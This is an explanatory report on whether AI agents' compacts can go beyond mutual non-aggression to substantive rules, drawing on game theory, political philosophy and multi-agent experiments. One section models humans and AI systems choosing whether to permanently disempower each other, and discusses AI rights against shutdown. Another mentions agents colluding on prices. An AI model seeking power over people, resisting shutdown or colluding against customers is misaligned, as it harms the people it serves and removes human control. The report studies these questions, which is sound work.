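# Whether compacts among AI agents can settle substantive rules or only prevent mutual harm

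## What a compact among AI agents is, and what the question asks

A compact among AI agents is an agreement that AI systems, or the companies and states that run them, make to bind their later actions. An *agent* here is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, and its *operator* is the company or state that builds or runs it. The principal and operator are often different, as when an assistant operated by a technology company acts for a shopper.

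A compact among AI agents may be a *harm-avoidance pact*, which only rules out acts that leave every party worse off, such as attacks on one another's machines. It may also set *substantive rules*, which settle questions on which the parties' interests differ, such as who gets what, who decides, and which duties hold. The question is how far agents can go beyond harm avoidance towards substantive rules. Agents with clashing aims may be able to agree only to leave one another alone. Or whatever lets them keep a truce may also let them write something closer to a constitution.

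### Who the parties are

The simplest case has two agents, each with its own principal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without talking to each other first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents that serve their principals faithfully can still conflict if the principals want incompatible things.

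Software is cheap to copy, and a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances, so a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may well be copies of the same model. This happened in *Project Deal*, a one-week classified market that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, held in its San Francisco office, with agents representing both sides of each sale. Copies with identical weights can still have different interests, since each works for whoever instructed it. Conversely, agents that do different jobs may have no separate interests. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding system whose planner, executor and reviewer have no objectives of their own, so they may need to coordinate but have nothing to bargain over.

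The parties to a compact can be hard to count. AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, as the law article *How to Count AIs* stresses, and what looks like one agent is often a group of instances of several models. A compact that binds an agent therefore has to specify whether it also binds copies the agent makes later.

Companies and states that operate AI agents can also make compacts. People negotiate and sign these, and somebody can sue or sanction a signatory that breaks one. Agents could make a deal in seconds, with no person reading the terms. Whether a compact belongs to the agents or their operators depends on who makes the decisions. Lee and colleagues give the example of trading algorithms that rigidly execute a firm's strategy, which interact constantly and at scale but form a society of firms. By the same reasoning, agents that only carry out terms their companies have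 fixed are instruments of an operators' compact. Lee and colleagues also hold that no true society of AI agents exists yet, partly because they think a society requires a large population with sustained interactions. A compact needs only two parties, so the lack of such a society does not rule one out.

The two kinds can also work together. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build agents that follow their principals' instructions except where doing so would breach a treaty. The agents would then be keeping a compact made by states.

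### Some terms from game theory

A *payoff* is a number that represents how much a party values an outcome, counting everything the party cares about. If a travel assistant's user would love a room by the beach, put up with one in town and hate to have none, the payoffs might be 4, 1 and 0. The numbers only compare outcomes for one party, so a 4 for one user need not be as good as a 4 for another.

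A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Two delivery robots that meet in a corridor and both keep right are in equilibrium, because a robot that switched sides alone would cause a collision. Both keeping left is also an equilibrium, and the definition doesn't determine which of the two the robots should choose.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose the agents of two firms can each raid the other's data store or leave it alone. Each firm gets 3 if both agents hold back and 1 if both raid. If only one raids, its firm gets 5 and the other gets 0. Raiding is better for a firm whether the other's agent holds back (5 rather than 3) or raids (1 rather than 0), so the only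 equilibrium is mutual raiding, though both firms would prefer mutual restraint.

An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no available change improves it for one party without making it worse for another. Mutual raiding is not Pareto-optimal, but the lopsided outcome of 5 and 0 is, because any change that helps the victim makes the raider worse off. Pareto-optimality therefore tests whether an outcome is wasteful and is a poor guide to whether it is fair.

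The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. If an agent selling a used bicycle has a firm offer of $60 from someone else, its disagreement point is $60, and it has no reason to accept less. AI agents can partly choose their own disagreement point. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an online essay, describes two agents that tell each other what they demand and what they will do if the talks fail, such as leaving the disputed resource alone or starting a conflict. A threat is an attempt to make the disagreement point worse for the other side.

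### Two companies and one computing cluster

This report uses one example throughout. Its story and its payoff for conflict are invented. The other payoffs come from a game that Stastny and colleagues use, an asymmetric version of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

Two companies share a computing cluster, and each has an agent that schedules its jobs. The first company runs long jobs that suffer badly from interruption, and the second runs short ones. Under rule A, long jobs finish before anything else starts. Under rule B, the companies take turns by the hour. If the agents agree on neither rule, the cluster sits idle. In open conflict, each agent kills the other company's jobs and corrupts that company's files.

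| Outcome | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: long jobs first | 4 | 1 |
| Rule B: turns by the hour | 2 | 2 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Open conflict | −3 | −3 |

Each company gains 3 from a promise that failed talks will end in an idle cluster and never in sabotage, and neither has any reason to want a different promise. Both companies would do better still under either rule than with an idle cluster, but they disagree about which rule to adopt. The first prefers A (a payoff of 4 rather than 2) and the second prefers B (2 rather than 1). Both rules are Pareto-optimal, so mutual benefit cannot decide between them. Stastny and colleagues call this a *bargaining problem*. Fairness does not obviously decide it either, since different welfare functions (formulas that rank outcomes by combining the parties' payoffs) favour different rules.

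The peace clause makes up a different share of a full agreement's value for each company. Under rule A, the first company gains 7 points over open conflict and the second gains only 4, with peace alone accounting for 3 points in each case. A party that expects to gain little from the substantive rule can therefore be fairly content with just a truce.

The cluster and the data raids also pose different problems. In the data raids, which are a prisoner's dilemma, everybody can see which promise to make, but each side gains by breaking it. In the cluster, the agents have trouble choosing between two rules, but once both follow the same one, neither has a reason to deviate, because its payoff would drop to 0. Real compacts will often have both problems. An agent might have to agree on a schedule and also resist slipping in extra jobs at night.

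### From no attack to a merged goal

The table lists five intermediate steps between a truce and a full constitution, each with a clause that the cluster agents might adopt.

| Step | Possible clause | What the companies would rank differently |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Neither agent damages the other's jobs or files | Very little, until someone has to define "damage" |
| Notice of incidents | Each reports a security breach within a day | The deadline and the detail, if one has more breaches to report |
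| Division of a resource | Rule A or rule B | The rule itself |
| Procedure for further rules | Votes in proportion to spending, or one vote each | Who will tend to win later disputes |
| Merged goal | One jointly trained system runs the cluster for both | How much weight each company's aims get in that system |

A clause's place on this scale depends on how each party ranks the versions of it that every party would prefer to having no such clause. If the rankings agree, the clause belongs with harm avoidance. If they differ, it is substantive, and more so the more each party would lose by getting another party's favourite instead of its own.

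The test classifies a clause by its wording, which can mislead. Agents that agree to "no attack" must still decide whether probing the other's system for weaknesses counts as an attack, and the company with the better probes will want a narrow definition. Some of the dispute over substance can therefore move into the peace clause. Conversely, a procedure can be easier to agree on than the division it would replace if neither company can predict which rulings it will want next year. The five steps are in rough order of ambition, and difficulty need not rise evenly from one to the next.

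Splitting a single resource, such as a dollar, is zero-sum, since one side's gain is the other's loss. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tests language-model agents that write their own contracts, points out that bargains over several resources leave room for trades that benefit both sides. For example, if the second company cares more about storage than about computing time, it might prefer rule A plus extra storage to rule B.

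People who think about very capable systems do discuss the top step, though it may sound far-fetched. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that AI systems might bargain over, for example, the allocation of computing power, legal settlements, or the contents of a jointly trained successor's specification, the document that lays down how a model should behave. The speculative essay *freeing thucydides* goes further and imagines the AI systems of rival states negotiating away their military power. Its author expects small agreements to ratchet towards comprehensive ones because, if terms acceptable to everyone exist, everyone would rather settle the balance of force for good than leave it open to challenge. On this view, a pact to avoid harm would be the start of a broader settlement. The author cites the federation of the American states and the European Union as precedents, but concedes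 that rival powers have never trusted a global institution with the force needed to bind them.

The scale measures only conflict of interest among the parties. By this measure, two sellers' agents that agree not to start a price war have made a harm-avoidance pact, even though their customers pay higher prices as a result. Hammond and colleagues treat such cooperation as a failure in its own right, which they call collusion. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a different standard, under which agents would also ask whether an agreement is justifiable to each party and to the outside institutions that enforce it. A clause can fail this standard wherever it falls on the scale.

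### Agents that transact for people

The question matters in practice only if AI agents meet one another with something at stake. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect them to in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another, and they think that without deliberate design a vast one will emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. In one of their scenarios, two personal assistants try to book the same lodging for the same date. One gives way, and the other pays it in a virtual currency that it then spends on a request that matters more to its user. This is a small but substantive bargain, because the two assistants must settle who gets the room and what the concession is worth.

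Agents' speed and unequal abilities in such an economy both affect the terms of a compact. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to supervise them in real time, and the guardrails have to be in place beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They suggest giving every user the same budget of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power, though they admit that a stronger agent might still bid more cleverly.

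Their argument is conceptual, and the trading figures from late 2026 support it only in part. Agent orders are growing very fast, but from a very small base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a vendor's count from its own network of merchants, puts agent orders in the week of Black Friday at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Shoppers placed about $20 million of agent orders through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).

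These are also purchases from shops, where an agent can usually only accept or reject the seller's terms. Project Deal came closer to a compact because agents haggled on both sides, but it was small. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each.

For now, operators write most of the terms on their own. In October 2026 the retailer Walmart announced rules under which agents get no card details and may not change a customer's payment method, as *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) reports, and it will block agents that break them. Amazon has shut Meta's agent Muse out of its retail site, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). If Amazon and Meta could both have profited from letting Muse shop there, they are in roughly the same position as the two cluster companies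 without a deal. Neither is sabotaging the other, but both miss the gains from an agreement.

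## Why peace is often thought easier to agree on than justice

Several political philosophers argue that parties with clashing aims can agree to stop fighting well before they can agree on who should get what. They would expect many parties to end up like Amazon and Meta, at peace but without agreed terms. Their reasons differ, and some apply to AI agents much better than others.

### Hobbes and the wish to leave the state of war

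Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagines people living without a government. He calls this condition war even on days when nobody fights, because everyone knows that an attack may come. His argument for leaving it runs roughly as follows:

1. People are equal enough to be dangerous to one another. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others.
2. Nobody is therefore secure, and it makes sense to strike first at neighbours who might do the same.
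3. Nobody can count on keeping what they produce, so people produce little and live in fear of a violent death.
4. Everyone who thinks clearly wants to escape this condition, whatever else they want.
5. Everyone therefore has reason to give up the right to do and take whatever they like, provided that others give it up too.

Hobbes thinks people disagree about good and bad because they apply the words to whatever they desire or dislike. But he thinks they can all see that peace is good, since each needs it to get anything else. This makes peace easier to agree on than any particular division of property.

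It doesn't make peace available on its own, though. Hobbes thinks promises without force behind them are worth very little, so people have to authorise a sovereign who can punish those who break them. The sovereign also decides who owns what, so people who can't agree about property still have to agree on who will settle it. Of the steps from a truce to a merged goal, Hobbes goes straight to a procedure for making further rules, and his version is extreme because a single authority makes them all. If the two scheduling agents could keep a truce only by handing the cluster to an administrator, both companies would care a good deal about who the administrator was.

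### Buchanan's disarmament agreement

The economist James Buchanan drops the premise of equality in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). An essay published by Liberty Fund (2013) describes his theory as a rational reconstruction of Hobbes. In the book's fourth chapter, online as Econlib's *Constitutional Contract*, he imagines two people on one island. If they left each other's stores alone, A would spend six units of effort to get ten units of bananas, and B would spend five to get twelve. But each notices that he may get more by raiding than by growing, and each then has to guard or hide what he has. They settle where neither gains by changing how much he grows, guards and steals. Buchanan borrows the term "natural distribution" for this outcome. It needn't be equal, and it involves no property rights, but each man can predict roughly what he will end up with. This gives them a disagreement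 point, which Buchanan thinks they need before they can negotiate.

Guarding and stealing produce no bananas, so both men gain if each cuts back in exchange for a cut by the other. Neither has to accept that the other's holdings are rightful, which is why Buchanan can put this agreement before any settlement about ownership. In Econlib's summary of the theory, the disarmament contract is the first of four parts of a constitutional contract. The others are a definition of rights, limits on the state that enforces them, and rules for collective decisions about public goods. People could therefore, in principle, agree to disarm without agreeing on the other three.

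But the men could disarm in many ways, and how much each man ends up with depends on which way they choose. Buchanan suggests that they might settle on a ban on all raiding because it is simple and obvious. Each man's crop would then be his own, which is already a rule of property. A man who raids well and farms badly might be worse off under that rule than under the natural distribution, in which case he would refuse it.

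Buchanan accepts that if two parties differ enough in strength, the stronger may disarm only under something like a slave contract, in which the weaker works for him and keeps a little more than bare subsistence. Both would still be better off than while they were fighting. So Buchanan shows that peace between unequal parties can benefit both, but its terms can be very one-sided about who gets what.

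### Harman on harming and helping

Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that unequal power explains why most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. They think, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others.

Harman's main premise is that moral duties come from an implicit bargain among people with different powers and resources. Anyone can get hurt, so rich and poor, strong and weak all gain from a strict duty not to harm. A strict duty to help would mostly benefit the poor and weak, while the rich and strong would have to provide most of the help, so they resist it. The parties compromise on a strong ban on harm and a much weaker duty to help.

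Of these arguments, this one most clearly explains why peace would be easier to agree on than justice, because it shows who resists the further terms and why. It also implies that the difference in difficulty should shrink when parties expect to give and receive help about equally. For example, two agents with similar budgets and failure rates might readily agree to run each other's urgent jobs during an outage, which goes well beyond agreeing not to attack each other.

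*Reply to Harman* (1980) objects that such a bargain could explain why people hold their moral beliefs without justifying them. Suppose the poor accepted a weak duty to help only because the rich refused a stronger one. Someone who learned this would have less reason to believe that harming really is worse than failing to help. The objection also matters in practice for a compact, because a party that knows it accepted poor terms out of weakness has a reason to reopen them once it is stronger.

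### Rawls on treaties that depend on a balance of power

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls calls an agreement with this weakness a modus vivendi. His model is a treaty between two states with opposed aims. They choose terms that neither gains by breaking, so both comply, but either would pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. Rawls gives the example of Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They could tolerate each other while neither was strong enough to win, but toleration would have lapsed when one side became dominant.

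He reasons that the parties comply because compliance benefits them at their current relative strength. That relative strength changes over time, so the peace is only as stable as the balance of power.

Rawls contrasts this with an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. They would keep to those principles even if their group became powerful. So an agreement on justice may be harder to reach than a truce but easier to keep. Rawls thinks a truce can develop into a consensus, because people who live under fair institutions for long enough may come to value them for their own sake.

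### Gauthier's case that bargaining can deliver justice

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues that self-interested parties can agree on more than peace. In his view, rational bargaining selects particular terms, and rational parties will then keep them.

Gauthier begins by restricting which advantages count toward the disagreement point. Under what he calls the Lockean proviso, nobody may count advantages gained by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. This rules out plunder and stops a party from improving its position by threatening sabotage.

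He then looks at how much each party gives up. A party's claim is the most it could get from a deal that leaves the others no worse off than their baseline. Its relative concession is the share of that possible gain which it forgoes:

relative concession = (claim − payoff under the deal) ÷ (claim − baseline)

Gauthier's principle is to choose the deal whose largest relative concession is as small as possible. In the cluster example, the baseline is an idle cluster, worth 0 to each company. The first company can claim 4 and the second can claim 2. Under rule A (long jobs first), the second company gives up half of its possible gain. Under rule B (turns by the hour), the first gives up half. If the companies toss a fair coin between the rules, or use each for half of the weeks, they get 3 and 1.5 on average, and each gives up a quarter. No other mix makes the largest concession smaller, so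 this is the right choice under Gauthier's principle.

The baseline affects the answer. If the baseline were instead open conflict, worth −3 to each company, rule A would apply about 59% of the time under the same formula. A promise of no sabotage therefore affects the schedule too, because it changes what each company is entitled to ask for.

The last step concerns compliance. Gauthier distinguishes opportunists, who cheat whenever they would gain from it, from "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with others they expect to cooperate. He assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can't read their minds but can judge their dispositions better than by guessing.

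The data raids, in which mutual restraint is worth 3 and mutual raiding 1, show how this could work. Suppose half of all agents are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time. When one meets an opportunist, it is fooled 20% of the time. If all remaining meetings end in mutual raiding, constrained maximisers average 1.7 and opportunists 1.4. If opportunists fool them 40% of the time instead, the averages become 1.6 and 1.8, so opportunists do better.

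Critics have attacked every part of Gauthier's argument, including his division rule. John Nash and other bargaining theorists derived different rules from axioms that look just as reasonable, so it is doubtful that rationality alone leads to Gauthier's.

A harder challenge to the proviso is that a party that does well by plunder seems to have no self-interested reason to accept a baseline that excludes it, so Gauthier may be assuming part of the morality he wants to derive. He answers with a story aimed at Buchanan's natural distribution. Masters who are tired of paying for guards free their slaves in return for a promise to keep serving them. Once the guards have gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep the promise. Terms won by force need force to maintain them, and the expense gives many strong parties a good reason to offer better terms. But the story gives no such reason to a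 master whose guards cost less than fair wages, because he can keep the guards.

Critics such as the economist Ken Binmore, in *Playing Fair* (1994), also doubt the argument about compliance. Binmore argues that even if a party benefits from looking like a cooperator, it benefits more from cheating when it is time to act, so a rational party would try to appear cooperative without being disposed to cooperate. Whether the argument about compliance succeeds then depends largely on how hard that disposition is to fake.

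Finally, Gauthier's morality covers only those who have something to offer. He accepts that it excludes animals and people with severe congenital disabilities, which many readers take as proof that the theory isn't about justice. So even if his argument succeeded, it would secure fair terms only for the parties to a compact.

### Stein on what makes an agreement hard

The political scientist Arthur Stein gives a reason to doubt that peace is easy to agree on and justice hard. His article *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982) describes two kinds of situation in which states need agreements. In a *dilemma of common interests*, all would be better off cooperating, but each gains by cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so the parties need precise terms and ways to detect violations. In a *dilemma of common aversions*, all want to avoid some outcome and can do so in several ways, which they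 may rank differently. Choosing one may be hard, but once they have chosen, nobody gains by departing from it.

In Stein's terms, the data raids are a dilemma of common interests and the choice of a schedule for the cluster is a dilemma of common aversions. A ban on attacks is a matter of common interests whenever an agent would gain from a secret attack, even though it sounds like a common aversion. Peace can thus be easy to agree on but hard to maintain, while a substantive rule that was hard to agree on can be self-enforcing.

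### Law in place of shared values

In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson applied a version of this contrast to AI. He argued that people should care less about whether future robots share their values than about whether robots and people accept the same law. He pointed out that someone who had to emigrate would look for a country where they could prosper and where theft and violence were rare, rather than choosing one by its inhabitants' values.

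Hanson continues the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that powerful machines with the wrong values would be a disaster. Hanson argues that people already keep the peace with strangers through trade, contract, law and treaties. For these to work, people must be able to make commitments and monitor important acts. They must also know what behaviour to expect from each other and speak languages that can be translated, but they don't need the same goals. Similar tastes can even make peace harder to keep, since two groups that both love sea views will compete for the same coast. He recommends that people and robots live among each other and keep the peace through the same institutions, so that no obvious line divides "them" from "us".

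Hanson's proposal requires much more than a truce. The law he has in mind includes property and contract, and he expects people whose labour is no longer worth much to live on what they own. The parties can disagree about ultimate values but must still accept a rule about who owns what.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that "shared values" is ambiguous. An AI and a person might each want pleasure for themselves, in which case the person gains little from the similarity. If the AI instead wants the *person* to have pleasure, the person would do far better than by trading with it. This comparison seems right, but it doesn't show that anybody can build such an AI, and Hanson's argument matters most if nobody can.

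In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) also seek an approach that doesn't depend on shared values. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would come to agree on ethics, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. Some people think fairness means equal shares, while others think shares should depend on need or effort, and more education doesn't seem to end the dispute. On their account, societies hold together because courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise manage such conflicts without violence. Someone who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling because the procedure seems valid, because the state would enforce the ruling anyway, or because the system serves her well overall.

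Leibo and colleagues say that living together involves more than a stable peace with little conflict. Their examples of useful institutions include traffic laws and property regimes, which set substantive rules. They also doubt that very modest aims avoid disagreement. Almost everyone supports preventing human extinction as a slogan, but anyone making a concrete plan has to decide which sacrifices are acceptable now and which parts of human life most need preserving.

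Leibo and colleagues separate agreement on a rule from agreement on why the rule is right. The cluster companies could agree to take hourly turns without sharing a theory of fairness. Leibo and colleagues also list coercion among the things that keep people in line, and they want power spread across many centres so that nobody can dominate, but their argument doesn't show how to get institutions started. Agents with no court or regulator above them would first have to agree on one.

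### Trade before peace

The law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reverses the usual order, in which peace is easier to agree on than justice. It models conflict between humans and AI systems with different goals, treating each group as a single player. Each player can attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack, because each does better by attacking whatever the other does.

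Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AIs could not credibly promise by contract not to attack each other. If an AI broke such a contract by destroying humanity, there would be no court to hear the case and perhaps nobody to bring it.

A legal right not to be switched off or deleted wouldn't reliably help either. Such a right benefits AI systems only at humans' expense, so the systems would doubt that humans would keep honouring it, especially if humans feared that AI was growing stronger and saw an advantage in striking early. The right may also be too small to make obedience better for the AI than war. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to achieve that. They would then get at most 2,999 from exploiting the AI, less than the 3,000 from leaving it alone.

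Small trades are different because courts can enforce them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and whichever side cheated would have to pay damages. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Humans and AI systems in this scenario keep the peace without ever signing a peace agreement, because war would end the trade.

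The article holds that a general promise of peace is not credible, but that small, repeated trades are. Those trades require AI systems to have substantive rights to own property, make contracts and sue, so in this case the substantive rights come first and peace follows from them.

The result is less secure than Salib and Goldstein suggest. These are the payoffs once enough trade is possible:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems trade |
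|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **Humans trade** | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peaceful trade is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Trade has turned the dilemma into an easier problem, but each side still has to trust the other not to attack.

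The model also ignores discounting, which means that later gains usually count for less than early ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed, but it can also mean that no number of trades is enough. Suppose that after each trade there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason. The expected value of trading indefinitely is then only 3,000, which is no better than a successful attack. These numbers are illustrative, and larger trades would change the result, but the peace depends on both sides expecting a long future together.

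Salib and Goldstein support this with research on people and states. For example, Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. The evidence is encouraging, but it doesn't involve parties that could permanently remove everyone else.

Their objection to peace contracts also applies only when a breach would destroy the enforcer. If one scheduling agent corrupts the other company's files, the courts survive, so a promise not to do so is about as enforceable as a promise to deliver a vaccine, provided someone can prove the breach. Justice is therefore easier to agree on than peace only in conflicts on the largest scale.

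### How well the premises fit AI agents

AI agents are sometimes roughly equal. Two copies of the same model are closer in ability than any two people, though one may have much more computing power or wider access to other systems. The equality may not last, because an operator can upgrade its agent or add a thousand copies overnight. Rawls's worry about shifting power then applies over days instead of decades. Great inequality also removes the reason to bargain. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to systems of moderate power, because people can control weaker ones and much stronger ones might need nothing from people.

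Agents with access to shared systems can harm one another's work. But Hobbes's and Harman's arguments also depend on the strong having something to fear, and this assumption is less secure for agents. An operator can restore a deleted agent from a backup and lose only a few hours, whereas a person's death is permanent. The lasting damage mostly falls on principals, who may lose money or have their secrets made public. An agent has reason to value peace for their sake only as far as its training and instructions make it care about such losses. A peace clause should therefore be an easy first step where the principals' losses would be permanent, but it is worth much less to a party that can restore everything.

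The assumption of stable identity fits AI agents worst. Salib and Goldstein suggest that many copies with identical goals might count as one decision-maker if they can coordinate, which would at least make it easier to count the parties at a given moment. But the arguments also require the parties to last. Gauthier's cooperators need dispositions that persist long enough for others to recognise them, and repeated trade requires a lasting partner. Rawls hopes that a truce will grow into real allegiance, which takes even longer. An operator can retrain or replace a model between deals, and the new model may have neither the old one's dispositions nor any memory of its promises. Companies and states last longer, so an agent's promise can have the continuity these arguments require if its operator answers for whichever model it runs next.

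## Choosing among terms that all sides prefer to no deal

The two cluster companies need a principle for choosing between rule A (long jobs first, worth 4 to the first company and 1 to the second) and rule B (turns by the hour, worth 2 to each). Bargaining theorists have proposed several principles that are all impartial between the parties, but they lead to different results in this case.

### Four formulas for a fair deal

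Write v₁ and v₂ for what the two companies get from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ for what they get at the disagreement point. Write m₁ and m₂ for the most that each could get from any deal the other would accept. Stastny and colleagues list four common solutions:

| Solution | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | maximise v₁ + v₂ | The largest total |
| Egalitarian | maximise the smaller of v₁ − d₁ and v₂ − d₂ | The most for whoever gains least |
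| Nash | maximise (v₁ − d₁) × (v₂ − d₂) | The largest product of gains |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (v₁ − d₁) ÷ (m₁ − d₁) = (v₂ − d₂) ÷ (m₂ − d₂), at a Pareto-optimal deal | Each gets the same share of its best possible gain |

Under the utilitarian formula, the companies adopt rule A because it gives them 5 in total, against 4 for rule B. Under the egalitarian formula, they adopt B because the lowest gain is 2 under B and 1 under A. The Nash product is 4 for either rule, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives the companies 3 and 1.5 on average and raises the product to 4.5, higher than any other mix. With two parties, the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula is equivalent to Gauthier's principle of making the largest relative concession as small as possible, and both also lead to the coin toss here.

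Each formula has a known weakness, so neither company can easily dismiss the other's favourite. The utilitarian and egalitarian results depend on the units each party uses to measure its payoffs. If the second company triples all its payoff numbers, its preferences stay the same, but the utilitarian formula now gives B instead of A (8 against 7), and the egalitarian formula gives a mix in which A applies 80% of the time. Unless the parties share a common unit, such as money, an operator could improve its terms just by having its agent report bigger or smaller numbers.

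The Nash answer doesn't change with the units, but, oddly, it can leave one company worse off when an outcome improves only for the other. Suppose an upgrade to the cluster raises the first company's payoff under rule A from 4 to 6 and affects nothing else. Under the Nash formula, A now applies 75% of the time, and the second company's average falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula, its average falls only to about 1.43. Under the egalitarian formula, the companies stay with B and it still gets 2.

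The Nash formula also gives less to a party that dislikes risk. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two agents divide a pie and one is risk-averse. That agent gets a third of the pie under the Nash formula and about 38% under Kalai-Smorodinsky. An operator that makes its agent cautious may therefore get worse terms.

### How threats change the terms

Of the four formulas, only the utilitarian one does not depend on the disagreement point. The next table gives the schedule for four disagreement points. Where one rule wins outright, the Nash products for the two rules are in brackets.

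| If talks fail, the companies get | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (idle cluster) | A | B | A half of the time | A half of the time |
| −3 and −3 | A | B | A (28 against 25) | A 59% of the time |
| −1 and −5 | A | A | A (30 against 21) | A 74% of the time |
| −5 and −1 | A | B | B (21 against 18) | A 40% of the time |

A harm-avoidance pact moves the companies from one of the lower rows to the top row. Both gain from the pact if the talks fail, but it also changes what they agree on if the talks succeed.

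This happens even when conflict would cost both companies 3 points. Under the Nash formula, the pact replaces rule A with a coin toss between A and B, so the first company's average payoff falls from 4 to 3 and the second's rises from 1 to 1.5. Relative to what is in dispute, losing 3 points is worse for the second company. The loss is three times the difference between its payoffs under A and B, but only one and a half times that difference for the first company. The second company therefore has more to fear from failed talks, and the pact removes that disadvantage.

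A party with a strong threat can lose by giving it up. In the bottom row, the first company would lose 5 in a conflict and the second only 1, and the second gets its favourite rule, worth 2. After the pact it gets 1.5. If the pact doesn't change the chance that talks fail, the second company gains from signing only when that chance is above one in three. Below that, it has a reason to refuse the pact or to sign only in return for a promise of rule B, which would tie the peace clause to a substantive rule. Safe Pareto improvements are one attempt to avoid this problem. They change how agents play in a way that leaves no party worse off, however the original game would have gone.

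### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where principals train their agents on different welfare functions and the agents then fail to coordinate. They tested how much damage this does in four repeated games, using small neural networks and other simple learners.

Two of the games, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, each have one obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour, so cooperation means taking only coins of one's own colour.

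In the other two games, players can cooperate in several ways. One game uses the payoffs of the cluster example. The other is a new version of the Coin Game in which some coins can be taken only if both players step on them together, and one player profits more from these coins than the other. Each player can also take certain coins alone. A utilitarian pair always takes the shared coins. A pair that cares about inequality sometimes lets the player who profits less take a coin alone.

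Some agents used a method that accounts for how an opponent learns. Others used a version of tit-for-tat, learning a cooperative policy that maximises a given welfare function and switching to punishment when their partner stops cooperating. Stastny and colleagues compared *self-play*, between agents that trained together, with *cross-play*, between agents that trained separately.

In the games with one obvious form of cooperation, agents usually cooperated in cross-play too. In the two games without one, they did somewhat worse in cross-play if they shared a welfare function and much worse if they didn't. On a scale where 0 is failed cooperation and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the welfare functions, two utilitarian tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 in the new Coin Game, while a utilitarian agent paired with an inequality-averse one scored 0.12.

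The trouble arose partly because agents mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating. When one player took a coin to even out the gains, the other sometimes classified this as defection and punished it. The same could happen on the cluster if one agent starts taking hourly turns and the other treats each turn as defection. The damage depends on how much the agents' policies actually differ. In the new Coin Game, the method that anticipates an opponent's learning produced mostly egalitarian agents, and pairing those with nominally different norms caused little extra failure.

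Stastny and colleagues then built a *norm-adaptive* agent, which can follow more than one norm. It works like this:

1. The agent starts with one welfare function from a list.
2. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its own list.
3. If its partner seems to be defecting, the agent punishes it.

The utilitarian agent scored 0.69 against this agent. In the game with the cluster's payoffs, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no welfare function in common.

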